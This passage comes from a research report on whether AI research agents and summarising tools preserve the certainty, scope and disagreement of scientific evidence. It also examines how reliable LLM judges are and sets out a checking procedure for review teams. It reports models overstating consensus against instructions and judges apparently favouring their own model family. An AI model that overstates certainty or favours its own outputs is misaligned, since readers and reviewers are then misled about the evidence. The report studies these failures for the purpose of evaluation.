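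Next, the researchers gave all 102 articles to three tools: NotebookLM, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, but they also classified 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. A tool that makes this mistake may treat a claim as supported by many studies when many authors have merely repeated it.

Each tool then wrote a synthesis on ten themes, including one on areas of agreement in the literature and one on its disagreements, unsupported assumptions and uncertainty. The prompt included an instruction not to describe anything as consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. Two experts rated the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Average ratings ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 for accuracy and from 2.3 to 4.2 for insight. Both experts rated every tool higher for accuracy than for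 insight.

Al Kalbani and colleagues average these ratings over all ten themes in their paper, and published the ratings for each theme, including disagreement, in a separate data archive. The paper does describe the experts' written comments on how the tools handled agreement. Output from all three tools was more confident on this theme than the articles justified, despite the instruction about consensus. NotebookLM's output even included the phrase "absolute consensus". One expert asked whether a model recognises degrees of certainty at all.

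One synthesis also stated as fact that the plume is a warm, moist layer. The scientists who first described the plume defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. This confusion is known, and several of the articles also describe the plume as warm and moist, so a citation check would have found support for the synthesis's description.

This evidence covers only one topic and one synthesis per tool. The two experts gave the same rating only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently, though both objected to the overconfident claims of agreement. One of them had led the original review. The prompt explicitly asked for disagreements, so the test cannot show whether the tools would have mentioned them without being asked.

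### What a low score means

A conclusion can score low in SciConBench without being false. In the clean room, the reviews contradicted only 6% of the facts that o3-deep-research wrote, but they neither supported nor contradicted another 49%. Some of these may be inventions and others may be true statements from studies that the reviewers did not discuss, but the score does not distinguish between them. This problem is especially likely to affect systems that write more, such as GPT-5.1, which wrote about 53 facts per conclusion, compared with about 11 in the reviewers' own.

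The scores also give every fact the same weight. Suppose the conclusion of the solvent review contains these six facts:

1. The solvent may raise the risk of kidney cancer in highly exposed workers.
2. The certainty of the evidence is low.
3. Two of the six studies found no increase.
4. All six are cohort studies.
5. The studies measured exposure in different ways.
6. Future studies should follow workers for longer.

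A summary that includes the first three facts has a recall of 0.50. A summary that reports the possible risk, the type of study and the need for longer studies has the same recall, even though it omits the low certainty and the conflicting results. Precision does not depend on the importance of each fact either. In the earlier example with ten facts, the contradicted fact lowered precision from 0.60 to 0.54, and the drop would have been the same whether that fact reversed the main finding or got a minor detail wrong. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not measure whether an error would change a decision.

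It is also unclear what score a human expert would get. When Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as answers, these scored 0.95, which shows that the method recognises a nearly perfect match. A second team of experts reviewing the same question independently would probably emphasise different facts and score lower, but nobody has tested this. GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.411 therefore does not mean that its conclusions are 41% as good as an expert's.

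The expert review used as the reference can be out of date or wrong. Age matters little in MedEvidence, because the models receive the same studies as the reviewers. The consumer tools, however, could use trials published after a review, and an answer that correctly reflected those trials might be counted as contradicting the review. This probably affected few answers, since the reviews were recent and, according to research that Jung and colleagues cite, most Cochrane conclusions stay the same when a review is updated. The problem could be greater in a test based on older hazard assessments.

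Lai and colleagues found an apparent typing error in Cochrane's published ratings for one trial, which affected three of the five sources of bias. In one case the model had matched the incorrect rating, so its answer became wrong when the rating was corrected. Another trial in their sample was retracted after the study ended.

When experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence, a single reference conclusion may represent only one side. A model could then score lower for describing a minority view that serious researchers hold than for omitting it. A fairer test for a disputed hazard would use a reference that sets out each defensible interpretation and how much support it has, as IARC's monographs sometimes do.

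## How reliable are the judges that score faithfulness?

SmoothScore and SciConBench both rely on an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Checking by hand is slow. Doctors working with Jung and colleagues needed about six minutes per fact, and GPT-5.1 wrote about 53 facts for each of 268 questions, so checking that one system would take around 1,400 hours. A judge makes such tests practical, but it makes mistakes. Researchers usually estimate how often by comparing its labels with people's.

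### Measuring agreement

Exact agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label, can be high just because one label is very common. Suppose two people check 100 claims in a summary. Both call 90 claims faithful and 2 unfaithful. They disagree about the other 8, and each calls 4 of those unfaithful. Their exact agreement is 92%. But each person called 94% of the claims faithful, so if they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 89% (0.94² + 0.06²).

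Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the raters had called half of the claims faithful and still agreed on 92%, kappa would be 0.84. Kappa can therefore be low mainly because one label is rare.

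Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, the estimate is twice the product of their average shares, or 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113. AC1 is then (0.92 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113) = 0.91. Researchers often prefer AC1 when one label dominates, but it can be high even when raters disagree about the rare label. In this example, the raters agreed on only 2 of the 10 claims that at least one of them called unfaithful.

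### Why human disagreement limits the test

Human labels also contain errors, which limit how well a judge can score against them. If two annotators each choose the right score for 76% of claims, err independently, and rarely choose the same wrong score, they will agree on about 58% of claims (0.76²). A flawless judge would match either annotator on only 76% of claims, and the comparison could not show whether the judge or the annotator was wrong on the other 24%.

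Singha Roy and colleagues compared SmoothScore's judge with two of their own researchers, who scored the same 73 claims from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written them. The two researchers gave the same score on 58% of claims, and the judge matched the first researcher on 56%, a difference of one claim. The researchers were within one point of each other on 96% of claims, and the judge was within one point of the first researcher on 93%. The judge therefore did about as well as a second person, although with 73 claims the 56% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. Outside experts might agree less with the judge than these two researchers, who helped develop the idea of smoothing.

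For SciConBench, two doctors labelled 129 facts for precision and 119 for recall, and a third doctor settled their disagreements.

| Raters | Precision: exact agreement | κ | AC1 | Recall: exact agreement | κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two doctors | 69.1% | 0.52 | 0.55 | 83.2% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Doctor and judge, average | 69.5% | 0.51 | 0.56 | 85.4% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

These percentages do not show that SciConBench's judge is better than SmoothScore's. SmoothScore has five possible scores, while SciConBench has three labels for precision and two for recall, and raters agree by chance more often when they have fewer options.

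The accuracy reported for SciConBench's judge, GPT-5.4-mini, may be slightly too high, because Jung and colleagues tested it on the same labelled facts they had used to choose it from three models and several settings. The judge also sometimes failed to recognise that two clinical terms meant the same thing, which could penalise systems that paraphrase more. Only 19 of the 129 facts contradicted the review, which is a small sample for judging how well it detects contradictions. The finding that about half of the consumer tools' answers contradicted a review depends on the judge detecting them correctly.

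A judge can also agree with people for the wrong reasons. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) correctly predicted 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets using only surface features of the texts. A judge could therefore get much of its score on such a test by responding to length or format.

### How common is smoothing?

The first annotator also flagged 62% of the claims that SmoothScore's judge flagged as materially smoothed (3 or more). At that rate, if a judge flags half of all claims, a person would confirm the flags on 31% of all claims (0.50 × 0.62).

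The true share of claims that a person would flag is probably higher than 31%, because the judge will also have passed some of them. Singha Roy and colleagues do not report how many. If a person would flag 10% of the claims the judge passed, the total would be 36% (0.31 + 0.50 × 0.10). If a person would flag 38% of them, the total would be 50%, which matches the judge's figure, but the person and the judge would have flagged many different claims. The judge actually flagged about 54% of claims across the seven systems, so a person would confirm about 33% of all claims and flag an unknown number that the judge missed.

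Applying the 62% to each system separately would be risky, because the claims that people scored came from only three of the seven systems, and the judge's errors appear to differ between them. The table shows average scores for the same 73 claims, including those from two other models that the researchers tried as judges.

| Who scored the claims | Claims by GPT-5.6 Luna | Claims by DR Tulu | Claims by Gemini Deep Research |
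|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

GPT-5, the judge used for the published results, was more lenient than the annotator towards Luna and harsher towards the other two. It scored Luna and Gemini 1.33 points apart, while the annotator scored them 0.75 points apart. The published figures may therefore understate the smoothing in Luna's reports and overstate it in Gemini's.

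### Did the judge favour its own family?

Judges may be biased towards text they generated, according to earlier research cited in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). GPT-5's leniency towards Luna, which OpenAI also made, fits this pattern.

However, favouritism is unlikely to explain why Gemini Deep Research came last. The annotator and all three judges ranked the systems in the same order, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a Google model, scored Gemini Deep Research further below Luna than GPT-5 did.

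The large gap between the GPT and Claude systems is less certain because none of the 73 claims came from a Claude system, so that comparison depends on GPT-5 alone. Favouritism could also have entered before the scoring, since GPT-5-mini extracted the claims and gathered the evidence.

The choice of judge affects the measured amount of smoothing much more than it affects the ranking of the systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same score as the annotator for only 19% of claims, and its scores were usually higher. If it had been the main judge, the headline rate would probably have been well above 54%.

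*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge favours verdicts it is told are its own. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed earlier verdicts, each described either as its own or as another model's. The description changed Claude's accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. This suggests that the label has little effect, but a judge could still favour text written in its own style.

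### Hedges, confident wording and citations

A faithful summary of a risk review often contains many hedges, so a judge that penalizes hedging would score good summaries too low. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* describes a test of this, called EMBER, in which researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were correct. The judges were given reference answers to check against.

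GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in their original form but only 73.7% after the researchers added expressions of doubt. For a small Llama model, the figure fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. People's accuracy barely changed, from 87.3% on the original answers to 87.0% on the hedged ones.

These judges are now old, and newer ones seem to handle hedges better. Yin and colleagues gave judges 500 pairs in which the correct answer sounded unsure and the wrong one sounded certain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 99.0% of pairs, and two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, in 92.8% and 92.4%. The questions had clear factual answers, so the test does not measure how well the newer judges distinguish "may" from "probably" when the evidence is mixed.

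The instructions to the judge also matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two answers more assertive shifted the outcome by about 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary judging method, and by at most 2 points with the most resistant one.

Invented citations misled the judges in Yin and colleagues' study more than confident wording did. When the wrong answer cited made-up research, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right one in 78.8% of pairs, but Gemma 4 did in only 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Warning the judges about this bias raised the figures to 90.6% and 74.8%. The bias could affect scores for research agents, whose reports contain many citations.

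### Planting errors in a faithful summary

A good judge in EMBER ignores hedges because they have no bearing on whether the answer is correct, but a judge of faithfulness has to assess them too. One direct test is to take a summary that people have confirmed is faithful, make one small change and see whether the score falls. For the solvent review, the starting text could be: "Low-certainty evidence suggests that the solvent may raise kidney cancer risk in highly exposed workers, but two of six studies found no increase."

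| Change | Edited text | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a caveat | Begins "Evidence suggests that the solvent may raise" | Fall |
| Raise the certainty | "the solvent raises kidney cancer risk" | Fall |
| Remove the dissenting studies | Ends at "highly exposed workers" | Fall |
| Widen the scope | "in workers" | Fall |
| Reword without changing the meaning | "no increase appeared in two of six studies" | Stay the same |

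The test needs the harmless rewording because without it, a judge that lowered the score after every edit would pass. The ordinary support check would probably not detect that the dissenting studies had been removed.

Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on seven judges, using single scientific claims from four fields. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others strengthened the claim by removing a hedge, deleting the conditions under which researchers had observed the effect, or adding a word such as "substantially". Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict.

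The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, but they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. All seven judges detected edits that widened a claim's scope more often than edits that made a claim stronger, with an average difference of about 12 percentage points. The low detection rate is a serious weakness for checking risk reviews, because deleted hedges and conditions are among the errors that the judges missed most.

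*Time to REFLECT* (2026) ran a similar test on research agents, planting one error in each of 200 final reports and checking whether a judge scored the original higher. The best judge, GPT-5.3-codex, did so for 47.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 35.0%. More than half of the planted errors therefore failed to lower the score from either judge. Equal scores counted as failures, so the judges did not necessarily prefer the damaged report in those cases. Judging smaller parts of a report separately worked better than scoring it as a whole.

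*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites an experiment by Doddapaneni and colleagues (2024) with 2,400 altered answers, in which LLM judges missed more than half of the drops in quality on average. The judges did better when given a reference answer. For a risk review, a reference could be a list of the findings, certainty ratings and disagreements that the summary should contain.

### Automatic metrics and human preferences

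Older automatic metrics compare a summary's words or meaning with those of a reference text. Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) tested these metrics in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*. They used summaries from six systems that wrote conclusions for Cochrane reviews from the abstracts of the underlying studies. People rated nearly 600 summaries and also chose, from pairs of summaries, the one that better reflected the reviewers' conclusion.

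The rankings from commonly used metrics were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the human rankings. Four metrics ranked a system called SciSpace first, but it came last in the human comparisons. ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, gave first place to the system that people ranked last for matching the strength of the reviewers' claims. The researchers got better results with one of their own metrics, which checked whether the summary and the reference covered the same patients, treatments and outcomes.

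The exact correlations are unreliable because they are based on only six systems, and all six are much weaker than current models. But the metrics' basic problem remains, because changing "may" to "does" alters only one word and hardly affects text overlap.

LLM judges can do better than these metrics. *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025) reports that GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63 for coverage and 0.55 for factuality, while several metrics designed to measure factuality correlated only weakly.

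Tests of research agents often check judges against people's preferences between whole reports. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examined this method using ScholarQA-CS2, which supplied some of SmoothScore's questions. Five experts ranked reports in groups of three and took 45 to 50 minutes per group. Hwang and colleagues also collected agreement figures from other benchmarks.

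| Benchmark | Experts agreed with each other | Judge agreed with experts |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 84% | 75% |

On ScholarQA-CS2, the judge's ranking of individual reports correlated at only 0.25 with the experts' ranking, or 0.36 where the experts agreed. The judge was better at ranking systems by their average scores, because averaging partly cancels out errors on individual reports. A judge can therefore help a review team choose between systems even if its score for a particular report is unreliable.

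Preferences also reflect many qualities, such as clarity, relevance and style, so an expert may prefer a report that reads well but has lost a caveat. Hwang and colleagues conclude that testing a measure of one quality, such as whether citations support claims, requires experts to label that quality directly.

### What human checkers can and cannot do

All these tests use human labels as the standard, but people also find some aspects of faithfulness hard to judge. In Wang and colleagues' study, two annotators classified how strong the claims were in the systems' summaries and in Cochrane's own conclusions. They agreed on 90% of the summaries but only 54% of Cochrane's conclusions (κ = 0.30). The summaries may have been easier to classify because their wording was highly repetitive, with some seven-word phrases appearing in up to 70% of a system's summaries. Certainty may therefore be hardest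 to judge in carefully written text, where small differences in wording matter most.

Readers can also trust confident text too much. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found this among native speakers of several languages. This is consistent with the EMBER result, because EMBER's human judges had the correct answer and most readers of a summary do not.

Expertise may not be enough to protect readers from unfaithful summaries. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with machine-learning expertise three abstracts of the same paper: one written by the paper's authors, one edited by a model, and one written by the model from the full paper. The participants could not reliably tell which was which, although they were confident in their guesses. They rated the edited abstracts highest, and their ratings also depended on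 who they believed had written the text. The questions covered impressions such as clarity and trustworthiness, so the study did not test whether readers noticed missing findings.

The closest evidence on missing content comes from SciConBench's recall task. The doctors decided whether the model's text covered each fact in the reviewers' conclusion. They agreed on 83% of these facts, compared with 69% when they judged whether the review supported what the model had written. The tasks had different numbers of labels, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was also higher for recall.

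Annotators for *Time to REFLECT* were even more consistent when they checked that a planted error was present in the altered version and absent from the original (κ = 0.86). They knew which error to look for, just as the doctors knew which facts to look for. People can therefore confirm an omission fairly consistently when they have a list of what should be there, but these studies do not show how often they would notice one without a list.

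## What should a review team do before relying on a summary?

A review team can make a summary more faithful by giving the model the full source documents and telling it to match its conclusions to them. When Singha Roy and colleagues tried this, about one in eight of the better model's main conclusions were still materially stronger than the evidence supported, so someone has to check the summary against its source. Several studies suggest how to do this well, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure below.

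### Giving the model the evidence

Singha Roy and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 61 ResearcherBench questions again under three new conditions. The models received the full text of the documents their original reports had cited, instructions to match the strength of their conclusions to the evidence, or both. Models with the full documents could not search the web. The table shows the share of main conclusions that scored 3 or more on SmoothScore, meaning their scope or certainty needed to change.

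| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report from web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

For both models, combining the instructions with the full papers helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Luna's share fell by about 4 percentage points with the instructions alone, 6 with the papers alone and 17 with both. This is probably because short search extracts don't give a model enough information to add the right qualifications, and a model may not use the full papers unless it is told to.

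The main message of a conclusion often stayed the same. One question was about how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing what it already knows. Using web search, a model concluded that the system should protect old knowledge softly and never freeze it permanently, although some of the evidence showed that freezing works. That conclusion scored 4. With the documents and instructions, the conclusion still recommended protecting old knowledge but listed both freezing and softer methods, and it scored 1.

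The improved reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals and contained about 10% fewer main conclusions, so the models did not reduce smoothing by writing less. Some of the improvement could still come from how the researchers measured it. They wrote both the instructions and the scoring rubric, so the instructions may have led the models to use wording that the judge scores well. SmoothScore also detects only conclusions that are too strong, so it cannot show whether the models weakened some well-supported ones. And the models received only documents they had already cited, so if Luna had missed the two null solvent studies in its first search, it would have missed them again.

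Other attempts to improve summaries have worked less well. Overgeneralisation became more common when Peters and Chin-Yee warned against inaccuracies, asking for balance barely changed the results in ConflictScore, and Williams' knowledge-graph retrieval hardly helped. A team should therefore give the model the documents the summary is meant to represent and specific instructions about certainty, scope and disagreement.

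The full documents that Sonnet 5 had cited came to about 324,000 tokens per report, so Singha Roy and colleagues also had the models revise their reports using only the supporting and opposing evidence that SmoothScore had extracted. GPT-5 scored the revised reports against lists of points that experts wanted a good answer to include.

| Material for the revision | Luna: tokens | Luna: change in score | Sonnet 5: tokens | Sonnet 5: change in score |
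|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +0.4 | – | +1.1 |
| Full cited documents | 117,000 | +4.1 | 324,000 | +9.7 |
| Extracted evidence | 11,000 | +4.4 | 65,000 | +12.0 |

The extracted evidence worked at least as well as the full documents and was a tenth to a fifth as long. The original reports had scored 68.3 and 64.4, so the gains were useful but not dramatic. Extra length alone does not explain the gains, because revisions without new material were also about one and a half times as long as the originals and hardly scored better.

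However, these scores measure a report's general quality, not smoothing, so the test does not show that extracted evidence makes conclusions less overconfident. It does suggest that a team with a long review could give the model a list of findings for and against each conclusion. A person could write that list, and the procedure below already produces one.

### Using disagreement to decide what to check

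If a team can't check everything, it can have two models do the same task and check the points where they differ. In *EviSearch*, Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on papers about prostate cancer trials. Their system fills in a table with 133 details of each trial, such as its design, results and side effects.

Two agents extract details from a paper. One reads the whole paper, including images of its pages, and the other searches the text for relevant pages. A third agent extracts the details itself, then sees the other two answers and chooses between them. A separate verifier then reads the cited page and works out its own answer. The system sends a detail to a person if the first two agents disagree or the verifier cannot confirm the answer.

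This selected 15.6% of the details for human review, and those details contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them would raise accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, compared with 93.00% for reviewing a random 15.6%. Both estimates optimistically assume that the person corrects every error they review.

The other 60% of the errors were outside the queue. Many were probably details that both agents had missed, so the agents agreed. When Ahuja and colleagues added to the queue every detail that both agents had left blank, accuracy rose to 98.04%, but a person then had to check 63.4% of the table. About a third of the original shortfall in accuracy was therefore in details that both agents had left blank.

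This limitation is serious for summaries of risk reviews because most of the models in earlier sections tended to overstate certainty. If two models both turn "may raise the risk" into "raises the risk", comparing their summaries will not reveal the problem. Different models might share fewer errors than the agents in EviSearch, which all ran on the same underlying model. A review team has good reason to check any claim on which models disagree, but agreement alone doesn't justify skipping the check.

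The researchers also tried deleting every answer that the verifier could not confirm, but 53% of the deleted answers were correct. An automatic checker should therefore flag claims for a person to review rather than delete them.

### Listing the source's claims first

The checker should read the source and list its key claims before opening the summary. Earlier studies found that people confirm an omission fairly consistently when they know what should be there, and a fluent summary can hide what is missing.

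In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots from around 2023 to answer background questions from 25 US government evidence reviews, and two experienced raters compared the answers with the reviews. For a question about care for adult survivors of childhood cancer, the raters gave the chatbot's answer 4.5 out of 5 for its structure but 1 out of 5 for its match with the review. One rater still called the answer quite helpful, although it conflicted with the reviewers' statement that the available resources had limited reach and effectiveness.

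For each key claim, the list should record the direction and size of the effect, the certainty, the scope and any disagreement. The table shows such a list for the solvent review and adds some invented details to the earlier example.

| Effect | Direction and size | Certainty | Scope | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye irritation | Increase; affects about 3 in 10 workers | High | Workers who handle the liquid | None |
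| Headaches | Increase; size unclear | Moderate | Workers who breathe the vapour | None |
| Kidney cancer | Increase; relative risk 1.2 (0.95 to 1.5) | Low | Raised risks only in highly exposed workers | Two of six studies found no increase |
| Lower fertility | Decrease; size unclear | Low | Women exposed at work | One of three studies found no effect |

The checker should copy the reviewers' own certainty terms and their explanation of any disagreement. If the review gives no certainty rating, the checker should write "not stated". The team should also decide at this stage who will use the summary and for what, because this determines which details it can safely leave out.

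A research agent's report may not have a single source to make the list from. In that case, the team should look for an existing expert review of the question and use that. If there isn't one, someone has to open the cited documents and search for studies the agent missed. In the weather test by Al Kalbani and colleagues, even the best tool missed more than half of the relevant articles, so checking only the citations could leave most of the evidence unexamined.

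### Matching the list to the summary

Suppose a model produces this summary of the solvent review: "The solvent irritates the eyes and probably causes headaches. Four cohort studies of exposed workers put the relative risk of kidney cancer at 1.2. Good ventilation removes the danger."

The checker looks for each claim on the list in the summary. The summary preserves the direction and certainty of the claims about eye irritation and headaches. It includes the kidney cancer claim but omits its interval, its low certainty, the two null studies and the fact that the raised risks appeared only in highly exposed workers. It leaves out the claim about fertility.

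The summary also attributes the figure of 1.2 to four studies, but the reviewers calculated it from all six. A checker who only searches the review for "1.2" will find it and may accept the sentence. It is safer to check what each number describes, including the people, the comparison and the studies behind it.

The checker then takes each claim in the summary and looks for support in the review. This exposes additions such as the sentence about ventilation, which the review doesn't mention. The sentence might be true, but the summary presents it as a finding of the review. The checker should also compare each citation with the study itself, since a real paper may not support the sentence that cites it.

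A language model can help with both steps by finding the passages a person needs to compare, but it should not be the only check. The judges Chen and colleagues tested missed most of the edits that mattered, so a claim that passes an automatic check may still have lost a hedge or a condition.

### Grading the errors

Some errors matter more than others, and a simple count can hide the serious ones. One approach is to classify an error as serious if it could lead a reasonable reader to make a different decision.

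| Error in the summary | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on fertility missing | Serious | A woman planning a pregnancy might have asked for other work |
| Ventilation "removes the danger" | Serious | An employer might stop providing gloves and goggles |
| Low certainty and null studies missing | Serious | An official might replace the solvent with a substitute that nobody has studied as well |
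| "Exposed" instead of "highly exposed" workers | Serious | Workers with little exposure might leave a job unnecessarily |
| The figure 1.2 attributed to four studies | Serious for an official, minor for a worker | An official might think that every study behind the estimate found harm |
| Share of workers with eye irritation missing | Minor | Workers would wear goggles anyway |

How serious an error is depends on the reader, so the team needs to agree on the summary's intended use before grading begins. Otherwise, a checker who likes the summary may find a reason to call each error minor. Two grades, minor and serious, are probably enough, because a finer scale gives checkers more to disagree about without changing what they have to do. The team should correct every serious error before anyone uses the summary, however many other claims are right.

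If the team asks a model to correct the summary, the model may also change sentences that were already faithful, so the checker should compare the whole new version with the list. Correcting a short summary by hand is often quicker. A faithful version could begin: "The solvent irritates the eyes and probably causes headaches. It may also reduce women's fertility and raise kidney cancer risk in highly exposed workers, but the evidence for both is of low certainty and the studies disagree."

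### Having a second person repeat a sample

Colder Carras and colleagues found that assessors often disagree about how many errors a text contains, so a second person should repeat part of the check without seeing the first person's marks. That part should include passages from the source as well as sentences from the summary, so that the second person can also find omissions.

The team can also use the overlap between the two checkers to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose they check the same 20 summaries. One finds 8 serious errors and the other finds 6, and 4 of these are the same. The second checker has found half of the first checker's errors (4 ÷ 8). If the second checker finds half of all errors, the 6 errors they found imply a total of about 12:

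estimated total = errors found by A × errors found by B ÷ errors found by both = 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

Together, the two checkers found 10 different errors (8 + 6 − 4), so about 2 remain. The real number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, and two people are likely to miss the same subtle changes of wording. The estimate is also rough with so few errors. It is mainly useful as a warning when two checkers find many errors but few in common.

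Hempel and colleagues report that checking one chatbot answer usually took 10 to 60 minutes, partly because the raters had to look up claims that were not in the review. The models they tested are long out of date, but better writing doesn't make it much quicker to look up a claim. A team that wants a summary to save an hour of reading may save no time if it checks the summary properly.

### How many claims to check

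A review team can check every claim in a single summary with 15 claims. Sampling is more useful when the team plans to use the same model and prompt for many summaries and wants to know how often they contain serious errors.

Suppose the team checks 60 claims, chosen at random from many summaries, and finds no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero. If it were 5%, the chance of finding none in 60 claims would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The check therefore narrowly rules out a rate of 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, but it doesn't rule out 4%.

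The "rule of three" gives this limit without a calculator. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Claims checked without finding a serious error | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
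|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the team finds one serious error in 60 claims, the limit rises to about 8%.

There is no agreed limit on the rate of serious errors in summaries, but Cochrane has set limits for a related task, data extraction. *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) describes CESAR, a study of AI tools in about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Its researchers will stop using a data extraction tool if more than 3% of the data contain major errors, and they are aiming for 2%. To show that its summaries meet the 2% target, a review team would need to check 150 claims and find no serious errors. Even then, a summary with 15 claims could have about a 26% chance of containing a serious error (1 − 0.98¹⁵).

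The rule also assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't, because a model that ignores the certainty ratings in one review may get every claim from that review wrong. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of claims from each summary and r is how strongly errors cluster, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

If the 60 claims came from only four summaries, 15 from each, even mild clustering of 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 25 independent claims (60 ÷ 2.4). The limit would rise from 5% to 12%. Taking one or two claims from each of many summaries is therefore better than taking many from a few.

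Missed errors also weaken the result. If the checker notices only two thirds of serious errors, the limit for 60 claims rises from 5% to about 7.5%. A sample of the summary's sentences can't measure omissions, so the team should draw a second sample from the lists of key claims in the sources and count how many are missing from the summary. If the team changes the model, the prompt or the type of review, it needs a new sample.

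### Official guidance

Most official rules are for people who write evidence reviews. The most widely endorsed are the RAISE recommendations (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), which more than 30 researchers from several organisations have developed since 2024. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, distinguish between validating a tool (testing whether it performs well enough for a particular review) and verifying its output (checking that the output is correct). They say that screening studies and extracting data require validation, while drafting text requires human verification.

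Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, explains that RAISE currently recommends "proceed with mitigations" for all tools based on large language models. Authors must either verify the output themselves or test the tool within their own review. There is no agreement on how accurate a tool has to be. Flemyng advises teams to set their own threshold before testing, which prevents them from choosing a standard the tool has already met.

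A slide by Thomas and Hair is titled "Summarisation is not synthesis". Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* explains that a synthesis, unlike a summary, requires someone to consider whether the studies can validly be combined and to test how robust the result is. It reports that RAISE advises against using AI to interpret results or summarise across several studies, but considers it suitable for writing plain-language summaries of a synthesis written by humans. Nested Knowledge sells AI tools for reviews and warns that its guide is only its own interpretation, so a team should confirm these points in the RAISE papers.

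That distinction fits the evidence on smoothing by research agents. It also means that using a model to summarise the finished solvent review is more acceptable than using it to summarise the six studies behind it, because the reviewers have already judged how certain the evidence is and explained why the studies disagree.

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish evidence reviews, have issued joint rules based on RAISE. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. Authors remain responsible for everything they publish.

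In their position statement, Flemyng and colleagues ask authors to declare any use of AI to assess the certainty of evidence (including GRADE ratings), draft text on the overall strength of the evidence, or write plain-language summaries. Authors should also report the tool's name, version and date of use, what they used it for, and how they checked its output. A declaration lets readers decide how carefully to check a passage, but it doesn't make the passage faithful to the evidence. The statement doesn't specify how a summary should describe conflicting studies, how many of its claims someone should check, or what error rate is acceptable.

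According to *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, teams writing Cochrane rapid reviews should not fully automate a review or any of its steps. They must also report any judgement that an AI tool made or informed.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates treatments for the health service in England. Its statement *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024) requires companies and others that submit evidence to NICE to declare and justify their use of AI, and to use it to support people rather than replace them. The organisation that submits the evidence remains accountable for it. The statement mentions executive summaries and lay summaries as possible uses of language models, without endorsing these uses. It has no specific rule for preserving certainty ratings or reporting conflicting studies in such summaries.

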